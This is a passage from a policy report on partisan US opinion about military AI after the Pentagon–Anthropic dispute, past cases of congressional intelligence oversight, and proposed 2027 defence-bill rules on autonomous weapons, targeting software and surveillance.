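Responses to Data for Progress's two questions about compelling AI companies fit this explanation better than they fit loyalty to Trump. Republicans supported compulsion for military operations by 55% to 36%, but opposed it for analysing citizens' data by 52% to 40%. Both questions involved the same president and companies, so voters who merely trusted the president should have answered them alike. Hawks had less reason to do so, because collecting Americans' phone records does little to deter China. However, the military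 question mentioned China and Russia, which may explain some of the difference.

However, hawkishness may itself depend on who is president. The Reagan Institute's summer survey (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans had differed only modestly in their support for American leadership in the world for most of the past decade, until Democratic support weakened in 2026. A measure of hawkishness taken that year would partly reflect feelings about Trump.

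**Views of business.** Attitudes to companies do not seem to explain the split, because Republicans are much more willing than Democrats to make AI companies obey the military, even though they rate companies such as OpenAI more highly. In the Harris Poll's ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher (Axios, 2026). The gap has also widened for Nvidia, Meta and other AI-related companies. Anthropic's score differed by only one point between the parties (The Washington Times, 2026), so Republicans' support for Hegseth did not come with an unusually low opinion of the firm. The dispute may be why Anthropic lacks its competitors' advantage among Republicans, but this can't be checked because the Harris Poll first included Anthropic in 2026.

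Change Research told respondents that Anthropic's limits were meant to prevent misuse and that Hegseth believed companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. Both descriptions are fair, but naming Hegseth also told partisans which side was theirs, so the 64-point gap between the parties probably exaggerates their disagreement on the underlying issue. YouGov named neither Hegseth nor Anthropic and still found a 40-point gap.

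A survey experiment could separate most of these explanations. Pollsters could describe the same refusal to random groups, varying whether the order came from Trump, a future Democratic president or an unnamed one, and whether the company was Anthropic or a firm Republicans like better, such as Elon Musk's xAI. If trust in the president matters most, naming a Democrat should reverse the parties' answers, but hawks should give the same answer whoever is president. To test cue-taking, pollsters could tell one group that Trump supports a law requiring human approval and another that he opposes it. The evidence so far suggests both that Republicans were already more willing to trust the military with AI and that their leaders' attack on Anthropic widened the difference.

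### Divisions inside the parties

Republicans are more divided than Democrats on autonomous weapons. In ITIF's survey, 48% of Republicans said the United States must develop AI-controlled weapons to stay ahead of adversaries, while 34% said it should ban them as too dangerous and unethical. When asked about deployment, 35% wanted to deploy the weapons and 44% wanted to research them without deploying them. Republicans were also split on mass surveillance with AI, with 45% calling it too dangerous and 40% calling it necessary.

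The Republican divide may follow attitudes to Trump's MAGA movement. The Marquette Law School Poll found that 78% of Republicans who view MAGA favourably supported using the military to force other countries to change, compared with 34% of other Republicans. The question did not mention AI, but a party this divided over using force is unlikely to agree on AI weapons.

Democrats are more united, though not unanimous. Just over a quarter supported letting the government compel companies to open their technology for military operations, and 28% supported using emergency laws against those companies.

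Voters from military families seem to have been divided between Anthropic and the Pentagon. They sided with Anthropic by 44% to 35% in the Change Research poll, a smaller lead than among voters as a whole. If such families made up about 14% of the sample, as they did in the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, the figures rest on about 200 people and the lead could be due to chance.

Women are warier than men in nearly every poll. In the Change Research survey, 48% of women and 36% of men thought the company should decide how the military uses its technology. When Quinnipiac asked about military surveillance with AI, men supported it by 51% to 41% and women opposed it by 47% to 39%.

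Differences by age are less consistent. Quinnipiac found that Generation Z opposed military surveillance with AI by 58% to 36%, while baby boomers favoured it by 53% to 36%. But in the Data for Progress poll, 37% of voters under 45 would let the government compel companies to help analyse citizens' data, compared with 25% of older voters. Perhaps younger people distrust the military's use of AI more than they object to the government giving orders to companies. The results may also differ because the under-45 group includes many millennials and the two polls reached people in different ways.

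### Did the split last until the autumn?

The parties were still fairly close on AI in general. In YouGov's July survey, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. Ortutay and Sanders reported in October that people in both parties worried about AI and that few Americans thought either party would handle it better, although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Democratic voters were more suspicious of the administration, but this had done little to make Americans trust the Democratic Party more on AI.

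Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons also held up through the spring. The Program for Public Consultation polled 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts between 27 May and 25 June, well after the dispute and the start of the war. Majorities of both parties favoured a treaty in every state and district, with support ranging from 59% to 87% among Republicans and from 62% to 90% among Democrats. The group chose questions on which earlier surveys had shown agreement, so its long list of shared positions does not show that voters agree on most issues.

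These later polls did not include a choice between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Republican opinion on that choice may have softened since March, or hardened after the appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September.

### Which demands could support a cross-party law?

A rule that a person must approve lethal force polls best. Republican legislators could vote for it without siding with Anthropic, because it would put into law what the military already says it does. The rule would probably have to exempt research and development, since nearly half of Republicans want the United States to build AI-controlled weapons. Those Republicans might still accept a treaty that also bound rival countries.

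A warrant rule for AI monitoring of Americans is almost as popular, and Republican support for it looks more durable, because most Republicans opposed giving the government compulsory access to citizens' data even with their own party in power. Only 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats wanted to renew the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act unchanged. Congress would need to focus the rule on citizens who are not suspected of wrongdoing. Republicans favoured the military by almost three to one on a question about "surveillance for security purposes", so their support might weaken if opponents could present the rule as a limit on such surveillance.

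Congress could attract both parties by limiting the government's use of AI, for example by barring agencies from using it to track citizens without a warrant. Letting AI companies refuse to help with such tracking would block many of the same uses, but Republicans would have to prefer a company's judgment to their own administration's. A right for companies to refuse the military is therefore a poor basis for a cross-party law, as is any bill that voters would see as a rescue of Anthropic.

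Even a well-drafted bill would need sponsors, and Trump might oppose it, which would give voters a partisan signal. Voters' views on war powers suggest how much agreement between the parties might survive that. In February, before the Iran war, 82% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans nationally wanted to cut off funds for military action started by a president unless Congress approved it within 60 days. By July and August, after Trump had ordered strikes on Iran, Republican support ranged from 41% to 83% across the 39 competitive states and districts, and was still a majority in 31 of them.

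## Has public distrust strengthened legislatures before?

Voters may not get a law even when they agree on a rule or distrust an agency. Some scholars argue that people demand more control over whatever they distrust, which would give a legislature both a reason to act and public support. Others find that distrust spreads to government as a whole and weakens support for anything it tries to create. Four American episodes allow a rough test of both views: the Senate's investigation of the intelligence agencies in 1975–76, the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness programme in 2002–03, Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, and the protest at Google over Project Maven in 2018.

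### Why distrust might produce controls

Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, tried to explain why people in countries with bad governments want more government intervention. In their model, families raise children to be either civic, meaning careful not to harm strangers, or uncivic. Uncivic people who start businesses pollute or sell shoddy goods, so a community that expects many of them makes it hard to start a business. The officials who enforce the restrictions come from the same population, so many of them are corrupt. A community can settle into either of two states. In one, people expect others to behave well, regulate little and see little corruption. In the other, they expect the worst and regulate heavily, accepting corrupt inspectors because they think unrestrained polluters would be worse.

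A 2008 draft of the paper uses data from up to 57 countries. The share of people who say one can't be too careful in dealing with others accounts for about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a business. Individual answers show the same pattern. In a 2006 survey of 28 post-communist countries, people who distrusted others were 4 percentage points more likely to think a planned economy might be preferable, twice the effect of being unemployed. People who distrusted the government or the courts also leaned towards a planned economy, although the government would have to run it.

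The link does not hold among poor countries taken alone. Aghion and colleagues also concede that they cannot easily separate cause from effect, because most things that might change trust could also change regulation. In their model, trust and regulation each reduce the other.

The model fits AI companies better than it fits the Pentagon, because it describes people who distrust private businesses and turn to the state for a remedy. People who distrust OpenAI or Anthropic may want the government to control those companies, even if they think poorly of the government. With military AI, the state is itself one of the distrusted parties. Distrust of the Pentagon helps Congress only if people see Congress as a separate body that could restrain the Pentagon.

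McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that Congress sensibly prefers to oversee agencies by responding to outside complaints. Critics had accused legislators of neglecting oversight because they seldom inspected agencies on their own initiative. McCubbins and Schwartz compared such inspections to police patrols and the system Congress prefers to fire alarms. Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to see what an agency is doing, object and go to court, and members step in when somebody complains. Members avoid spending time on decisions that nobody objects to and get credit for helping the people who complain.

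Fire-alarm oversight relies on outsiders to alert legislators to problems. Public distrust should make it work better, since suspicious people watch more closely and complain sooner. But people can only complain about what they know. A farmer knows when an agency has refused a subsidy, whereas people usually never find out that an agency has searched their phone records. In intelligence and defence, the alarm therefore tends to come from a leaker or a reporter. Even then, legislators don't always respond. Hall and Miler (2008) note that scholars know much more about the procedures Congress uses to control agencies than about when individual legislators decide to intervene.

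### Why distrust might prevent them

In *Why Trust Matters*, Hetherington argues that American policy has moved to the right since the 1960s, although the public has not become more conservative, because trust in the federal government fell rapidly. As people lost faith in the government that would have to carry out progressive policies such as welfare and food stamps, they supported those policies much less. An earlier article by Hetherington found that distrust also affects how people view the president, and concluded that low trust makes it harder for leaders to succeed.

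An inspectorate for military AI would also be a federal programme, with staff, a budget and commitments about its own conduct. If the finding about welfare applies here, a distrustful public would be more willing to help cancel a surveillance programme than to pay for a permanent body to oversee the agencies. It may not apply, because many taxpayers pay for welfare that goes to other people, whereas an inspectorate would protect the taxpayers themselves.

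The effect of distrust may also depend on news coverage. *How Trust Matters* (Hetherington and Husser, 2012) combined surveys from 1980 to 2004 with measures of media coverage. Trust in government influenced people's views on defence more when the media focused on defence. In 2004, when terrorism was in the news, trust influenced views on foreign policy and defence but not views on programmes aimed at racial minorities, which it usually influenced. Distrust of the Pentagon's AI may likewise affect policy mainly while military AI is in the news, which would give legislators limited time to use it.

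### The Church Committee and the surveillance law of 1978

Before 1975 Congress barely supervised the intelligence agencies. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Senate left this work to two temporary subcommittees that rarely met and kept no records. Typically only the chair and the CIA director attended. Senator Mike Mansfield proposed an oversight committee in 1953, but the Senate rejected the idea 59 to 27 in 1956, with ten of its sponsors voting against it. In 1970 a former intelligence officer revealed that the army was spying on Americans, and a Senate inquiry found that its targets included members of Congress. The army quietly ended the programme, but oversight did not change.

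Watergate showed that President Nixon's administration had misused the CIA, and in December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on anti-war activists for years. The Senate then voted 82–4 to investigate. The inquiry, led by Senator Frank Church, interviewed some 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. It exposed NSA projects that monitored messages entering and leaving the country and an FBI campaign to disrupt civil rights and anti-war groups. Its final report, in April 1976, made 96 recommendations and blamed Congress for much of what had gone wrong.

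The share of Americans with a "highly favorable" view of the FBI dropped from 84% in 1965 to 37% in 1975, according to Swift's *In 1975, an FBI Under Fire*. In a Harris poll of 1,394 adults in December 1975, respondents rated the CIA's work negatively by 49% to 32%, and 80% thought the FBI had been wrong to send Martin Luther King a note suggesting suicide. But those polled also agreed, by 48% to 31%, that tighter controls on the two agencies would be a mistake because the agencies sometimes know better than outsiders. Respondents rated Church's committee slightly negatively, by 40% to 38%.

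The statement about tighter controls gave respondents a reason to agree with it, so the poll probably overstates opposition to such controls. Plessey (1976) complained of the opposite bias in *Poll Data Regarding the C.I.A*, a memorandum to George Bush as he was about to take over the agency, saying that many of the questions begged for negative answers. Plessey also noted that the public's dislike of the investigators and its doubts about tighter controls contradicted the survey's gloomy tone. Together, the answers suggest that people condemned particular abuses without forming a majority for reform. This fits poorly with *Regulation and Distrust*, which implies that distrust should have brought a clear demand for control.

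Townley (2018), in *Spies, Civil Liberties, and the Senate*, gives public opinion a larger role, citing the 1974 elections, letters to Congress and the press. Townley also shows that the outcome depended heavily on how the investigators behaved. A White House commission investigated the CIA at the same time as Church's Senate committee, but it omitted its material on assassination plots from its report, so the public dismissed the report as a cover-up. A House committee quarrelled with the White House and leaked information, and the House refused to let it publish its report. All three inquiries faced the same distrustful public, but only Church's produced substantial reform.

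The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee on 19 May 1976, less than three weeks after the final report. The Rules Committee had first voted 5–4 for another temporary body to study the question, and the older chairmen gave way only after a compromise. The new committee got sole authority over the CIA's budget and legislation, but shared authority over military intelligence with the Armed Services Committee and over the FBI with the Judiciary Committee. The House set up its own committee in 1977.

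The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act followed in October 1978. It required the government to get warrants from a special court before wiretapping inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Section 108 of the act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 95-511*, 1978) also required the attorney general to "fully inform" both intelligence committees about this surveillance twice a year.

By then the public had lost interest. In June 1978, 85% of Americans thought illegal wiretapping and other electronic surveillance were probably going on, but Townley finds no sign in the polls that they wanted legislation, and neither the Washington Post nor the New York Times put the new law on its front page. It passed anyway, largely because the permanent committee already existed to work on it, President Carter supported it, and several former members of Church's staff were pushing for it from the Senate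 or the White House. In this case, public anger helped create a committee that could later legislate without public pressure.

The intelligence agencies kept much of their power. The Church Committee had wanted laws defining what each agency could do, but a bill to do this never left the Senate intelligence committee, because departments disagreed and Carter resisted detailed limits on his powers. Ford's attorney general, Edward Levi, had already issued restrictions on FBI surveillance. A former Church Committee staff member thought they were "pretty good", but said their purpose was to stop Congress from writing a charter. Carter put other limits into an executive order, which the Reagan administration revoked in 1981. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 left most spying conducted abroad to presidential orders.

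The measures Congress put into statute lasted longer. Congress amended the surveillance law repeatedly after the September 11 attacks, and the Congressional Research Service counts the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 among the measures that changed it significantly. But the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (U.S. Congress, 1978), as amended up to April 2024, still contains the section on reports to Congress.

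### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, began a programme called Total Information Awareness. It aimed to find terrorists by searching for suspicious patterns across many databases, possibly including private records of travel, purchases and medical care. Its head was John Poindexter, a former national security adviser. He had been convicted of deceiving Congress in the Iran–Contra affair, but an appeals court had overturned the convictions. Newspapers drew attention to the programme in November 2002, and both civil-liberties groups and conservative organisations opposed it.

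Pollsters seem to have rarely asked about the programme by name, so the share of the public that objected is unknown. General trust in government was not unusually low. The September 11 attacks had raised it for a time, as Hetherington notes, and Republicans controlled the White House and, from January 2003, both chambers of Congress. The distrust was directed at one project and the man running it, and it reached Congress through the press and organised groups, much as McCubbins and Schwartz would predict.

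Congress quickly moved to restrict the programme. A spending law of February 2003 cut off its funds unless the administration explained within 90 days what it would cost, whether it would work and how it would affect privacy. The law also barred the government from using the system on Americans without a further act of Congress. DARPA delivered the explanation in May and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. In July two senators publicised another of Poindexter's projects, a market for betting on events such as terrorist attacks. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, and Poindexter soon resigned.

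Section 8131 of the defence spending act for 2004 ended the programme, but made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for counterterrorism intelligence, which were described in a classified annex. Agencies could use these tools only in military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. In 2006 National Journal reported that two central parts of the programme had moved, under new names, to a research office housed at the NSA.

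The agencies kept much of the technology, and Congress had authorised this in a document the public could not read. The ban also covered only one programme, while many others used similar methods. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted 199 data-mining projects that federal agencies were running or planning.

Congress gained a modest tool later. A 2007 law required agencies to report every year on any data mining that looks for patterns suggesting terrorism or crime. It excluded searches that start from a named person, and many agencies wrote only a few pages. But unlike the ban, the law created a reporting duty that applied across the government, whatever an agency called its project.

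### Snowden and the USA FREEDOM Act

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The first was a secret order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, created in 1978, that required Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls. The order covered numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. The government relied on section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and the court had accepted that everyone's call records could be relevant.

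The intelligence committees had known about the programme, so in this case Church's reforms had kept some legislators informed but had not restrained the agency. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting the PATRIOT Act, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining the interpretation. Such secrecy makes it harder for overseers to build a majority in Congress for change.

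Public opinion turned against NSA surveillance slowly. In a Pew Research Center poll taken just after the first stories, 56% of Americans found the tracking of phone records acceptable and 41% did not. By January 2014, 53% disapproved of the government's collection of phone and internet data and 40% approved. The two polls worded the question differently, but a July 2013 poll with the later wording found 50% approving. Partisan loyalty also affected the answers. Democrats were more willing than Republicans to accept NSA surveillance under President Obama and less willing under George W. Bush.

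In July 2013 the House narrowly rejected an amendment to stop funding the bulk collection, by 217 votes to 205, with 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats in favour. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, then examined the programme and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation of a threat to the United States. A bill to end the programme still fell two votes short of the 60 it needed to advance in the Senate that November.

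Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015. Defenders of bulk collection could no longer win by blocking reform, because the whole provision would then lapse. In May a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. Section 215 lapsed for a day, and on 2 June the Senate passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 67 to 32.

The Act stopped the government from collecting phone records in bulk. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to search them for people connected to a particular number. The Act also allowed outside lawyers to argue before the surveillance court and required the government to release versions of the court's important opinions and publish surveillance statistics. These provisions made it easier for Congress and outside groups to oversee surveillance than the phone-records ban alone would have. The statistics showed,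 for example, that the NSA had still collected over 500 million call records in 2017 while pursuing only about 40 targets.

In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting the records it had gathered under the new system, because phone companies had sent it some of them in error. It then stopped using the system, and the legal authority for the phone programme ended in March 2020, when Congress let another expiry date pass without renewing it.

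The agencies kept their more important powers. Section 702 lets them collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, including messages Americans send to those foreigners. Congress renewed it in 2018 and again in April 2024, when an amendment to require a warrant to search that data for Americans' communications failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

### Project Maven and the Google protest

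The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects such as vehicles in drone video with AI, and Google was one of its contractors. When Google employees learned of the work, thousands signed a letter in spring 2018 asking their chief executive to cancel it, and some resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

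The public leaned toward the employees' view, but not strongly. In the Brookings survey that August, only a minority supported developing AI for warfare, though a larger minority did if adversaries were doing it. The distrust that mattered came from a few thousand engineers who objected to their own employer's part in the work. They could succeed without a law because they could embarrass the company and quit.

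The members of Congress who responded most publicly to the alarm blamed Google. In June 2018, Republican legislators and one Democrat wrote to the company that they regretted its decision, and criticised it for working with the Chinese firm Huawei while turning away from the American military. The defence policy act for 2019, which became law that August, directed the Pentagon to speed up its use of AI and to develop its own ethical and legal policies for the technology. Congress appears to have passed no law that limited Maven or addressed the employees' complaint.

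The Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, to propose ethical principles. The board took public comments and reported in October 2019, and the secretary of defence adopted five principles in February 2020. The principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, where governable means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. These are sensible aims, but the department can reinterpret or drop them, and they did not give Congress any new information or a right to receive it.

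The Pentagon kept the whole programme. Palantir took over much of the work, and the US military used the resulting Maven Smart System in the Iran war. Google's promise lasted until February 2025, when the company removed the passage on weapons from its principles. By 2026, Google's Gemini was on the Pentagon's own platform.

### What separated the cases

The four episodes left Congress with very different things:

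| Case | Who established the facts | What pushed Congress to decide | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church Committee | A Senate inquiry with access to secret files | The Senate majority leader, then a supportive president | Two permanent committees, a warrant court and twice-yearly reports |
| Total Information Awareness | Reporters, then a report that Congress demanded | The yearly defence budget | A ban on one programme, and later annual reports on data mining |
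| Snowden | A leaker, then an independent board | The expiry of section 215 | A ban on bulk collection, published statistics and court opinions |
| Project Maven | Employees and reporters | Nothing | Principles that the Pentagon can change |

These differences depended more on whether official investigators could turn a scandal into a detailed record than on the amount of distrust. With such a record, legislators could draft rules about known practices. The Harris poll found no majority for tighter controls in 1975, yet that episode had the most lasting effects. In 2018 nobody outside the Pentagon and its contractors had a comparable account of how officers used Maven's results.

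It also helped when Congress could not avoid a decision. Blocking a bill is usually easy, but the defence budget has to pass every year, and a power with an expiry date lapses if nobody acts. Budgets, however, seem better for stopping something than for creating an overseer. Senators could end Total Information Awareness in a few lines, without deciding who should oversee the next programme. This is close to what one would expect from Hetherington's work, although trust in government was fairly high at the time.

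Money and deadlines alone cannot explain the permanent committees. The committees also gave some legislators staff, jurisdiction and an interest in oversight that lasted after the newspapers had stopped asking questions. Older chairmen resisted these committees because they stood to lose authority.

Perhaps legislators build institutions when they distrust the president, whatever the public thinks. This explanation fits these cases nearly as well. In 1975 and 2015, the party opposing the president controlled both chambers of Congress, while in 2003 and 2018 the president's own party did. The 1978 law is evidence against this explanation, since a Democratic Congress passed it under a Democratic president, but it completed work begun under a Republican one.

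Four cases are too few to decide between these explanations or to show that any one factor was necessary. They are also not independent, because Snowden's disclosures concerned a court and committees created in the 1970s, and all of them come from one country with an unusually powerful legislature. Mansfield's proposal offers a slightly better comparison, since the Senate voted on similar plans twenty years apart and the main difference was what senators had learned in between. Vietnam and Watergate had changed much else, though, including who sat in the Senate. A larger problem is that all four cases became famous because an alarm reached the public, and nobody can count the secret programmes that people would have objected to if they had known about them.

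## What has Congress done about military AI since the dispute?

By early December 2026, Congress had drafted rules for military AI but had not passed any of them into law. The most important are in the House and Senate versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027. Congress has passed an NDAA, which sets defence policy, every year for more than six decades, so members cannot easily avoid the subject, just as they could not avoid the spending laws that ended Total Information Awareness. But negotiators from the two chambers settle the final text, and they often drop clauses that only one chamber wants.

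### What the law already required

Before 2026 Congress mostly asked the Pentagon for information about its own policy. The NDAA for fiscal 2024 required the department to notify the defence committees when it changed Directive 3000.09, its order on autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2025 act required annual reports on the autonomous weapons it had approved and deployed. The fiscal 2026 act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, also required the department to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. These requirements help legislators follow the policy but don't determine its content.

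The 2026 act also told the department to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing its AI models and a committee to study the long-term effects of advanced AI. It called for security requirements for the AI the department buys. The House passed the act 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20. The act's AI provisions cannot be a response to the Pentagon–Anthropic dispute, which became public two months later.

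### The bills of spring 2026

The first proposals to set rules by law came mainly from Democrats, who were in the minority in both chambers. Arms Control Today lists separate proposals from Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand, and one that Senator Mark Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on its Armed Services Committee, introduced another.

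Gillibrand introduced her bill on 2 June, and Schiff, Coons and Reed introduced theirs on 8 June. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting its NDAA on 10 June. Members often introduce bills at this time of year to show their colleagues language the committee could adopt, so these bills were probably never meant to pass on their own.

Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, would substantially restrict autonomous weapons without banning them. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. Each weapon would have to finish its attack within set limits on time, area and targets, or stop until people had reassessed the situation. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the targeting data, the software's decision logic and the operators' actions, in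 enough detail for a later review. It would also have to name a commander who is accountable for each engagement, however much the AI contributed.

Naming a commander in advance would help investigators, because the public tends to blame the operator less as the machine does more. But the bill defines this person as "the highest ranking commissioned officer" with command authority over the weapon. Read literally, this could be a general several levels above the people who launched it, who could be held accountable for a strike they had no real chance to stop.

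One clause would bar drones that lose their radio link from attacking targets that an operator had not already selected. The Pentagon's directive has a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, and Schiff would extend it to autonomous ones. That could remove much of their military value, since one reason to want autonomous weapons is that enemy jamming cannot stop them. However, the wording might let a commander who had selected "radars" as a class of target claim to have selected every radar the drone later found.

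The HALO Act also touches on the problem of officers who click through hundreds of software recommendations a day. Under the bill, testing "may include" checks on whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the recommendations. No other provision in the bill comes as close to testing human control, but these checks are optional, so the Pentagon could skip them.

The bill would also require weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI as they stood on 1 January 2025, before Trump returned to office, even if a later secretary rewrote them.

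Schiff's bill defines autonomous weapons loosely. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it can "select and engage" targets without further human action. The bill's wording is "identify, select, or engage", and the "or" might bring in a missile that only recognises a target a pilot has already chosen, though the bill elsewhere treats such missiles as semi-autonomous. The classification matters because only autonomous weapons would need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. Some defensive weapons that operators supervise, such as those that protect a ship from a sudden missile attack, would be exempt from this review unless they operated over densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

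### The Senate committee's text

According to Arms Control Today, the Senate committee's rules for autonomous weapons and AI largely follow the Coons–Reed bill and include substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules into the base text of its NDAA, so they did not need a contested amendment. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman, reported the bill to the Senate on 15 June. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has one section on policy for autonomous weapons and AI and another on "human oversight of use of force".

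The main clause would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive that the department has never clearly defined. Putting it in a statute would stop a secretary from deleting it, but would not by itself settle whether an officer must approve each target. Weapons must also be designed and used so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", but a commander can be responsible for every target an autonomous weapon attacks without having chosen any of them.

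The committee tried to make the phrase more specific by listing what a system must have. Operators must be able to supervise it, intervene and end its operation. The system must have fail-safe mechanisms that let them take manual control, and it must give them adequate monitoring data. As written, these requirements would rule out a weapon that nobody could recall. But they concern what operators are able to do, so a weapon could meet all of them even if its only supervisor were also watching forty other weapons.

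Systems would also have to keep records of "target selection data and logic". A simple weapon such as a radar-seeking drone can log the signal it detected and the rule that matched it, but a large neural network has no comparable rule to log. If the department saved the model's inputs, output and version, investigators could rerun the case, but that might not explain the answer. The HALO Act would also require records of operators' actions, so a reviewer could see whether someone had spent ten minutes or two seconds on a recommendation.

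The committee would put the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office tests weapons under realistic conditions, would have to ensure that systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. But the administration's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, Arms Control Today reports. If Congress approved the new duty and the cut, a much smaller office would have to test more weapons, and more complicated ones.

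Another clause would create a repository for data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be one of the more useful provisions, because twenty near misses from different units would reveal a defect that may look like bad luck in a single case. If legislators could see the data, the repository might also give Congress something like the detailed evidence that the Church Committee had and the critics of Project Maven lacked.

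The clearest prohibition would bar the Pentagon from using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. As Arms Control Today describes it, the prohibition also does not cover advice, so an AI system could still analyse radar data and warn a president of incoming missiles. Schiff's bill is broader here, because it would keep a person in the chain of decisions for actions "critical to informing" a president's decisions as well as for carrying them out.

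The same Senate text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, and largely endorses its embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. The bill would also set up a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, whose responsibilities would include joint training and doctrine. The Pentagon could use more of these weapons and still test them, but the two instructions are not equally easy to follow. Officials can show that they have fielded more drones, while there is no agreed measure of whether human judgment was "appropriate".

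### The House plan for software that recommends targets

The House Armed Services Committee instead addressed programs like Maven, which Directive 3000.09 seems to miss because they only recommend targets. The committee's bill would direct the Pentagon to revise the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The department would have to establish or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. This includes systems for planning operations, developing targets and "weaponeering", which means choosing the munition and how to use it.

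Bryan Clark, of the Hudson Institute, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". Planners used to ask software for a way to strike a target they had already picked. Now they ask it which targets are worth striking, what to use against them and how to carry out the strike. In the older process, many planners with different expertise worked on the plan and could catch one another's mistakes. Software may consider the same factors, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how the software reached its decision.

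Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the service's former chief information officer, said that using AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". But he worried that Congress and the Pentagon might not loosen restrictions fast enough as the technology improved. Guidelines are easier to revise than a statute, which is one argument for the House's approach.

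The House plan would cover the kind of AI the military is known to have used in Iran, but it would let the Pentagon decide what the guidelines require. A guideline requiring officers to "review" each recommendation could satisfy the plan without giving them more time to do so. The Senate's requirements are more specific, but they focus on weapons and so may leave out much planning software. Negotiators could combine the two by applying the Senate's rules on records, testing and incidents to the systems the House wants to cover. That would be stricter than either version, so it may be the compromise the Pentagon would resist most.

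### Where the defence bill stood in December

The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 defense bill on 4 June after heated debates about the Iran war and other subjects (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The full House passed its version in July, 216 to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The final bill could still gain support. A year earlier, the House passed its first version of that year's bill 231 to 196, and the later compromise won over many Democrats.

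The Senate was slower than the House. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed its own. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, which urged Congress to put robust AI rules in the final act.

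By then much of the argument about AI in the bill concerned exports. On 17 November, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the bill should not harm the AI chip industry. On 3 December lawmakers were still seeking Trump's approval for stricter controls on chip exports, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. The House Armed Services Committee's public page for the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, lists the House text but no compromise version. Negotiators seem not to have published one by early December, so the rules on human judgment and targeting software were still proposals.

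Congress can fund new weapons without waiting for those rules, because the NDAA authorises programmes while a separate law provides the money. *Defense, 2027*, a summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican members, describes a spending bill of nearly $1.1 trillion and lists drones among the bill's significant investments.

### Surveillance

Autonomous weapons were only one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow. On the other, mass surveillance of Americans, the Senate committee's text is less specific than the bills from Schiff, Slotkin, Gillibrand and Kelly, according to Arms Control Today. The difference is plain in the HALO Act, which would forbid the Pentagon to:

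- use AI to track or infer the location of anyone in the United States, including with data from brokers, without an individual court order or other specific legal authority;
- use AI to profile or monitor people solely because they exercise rights such as free speech;
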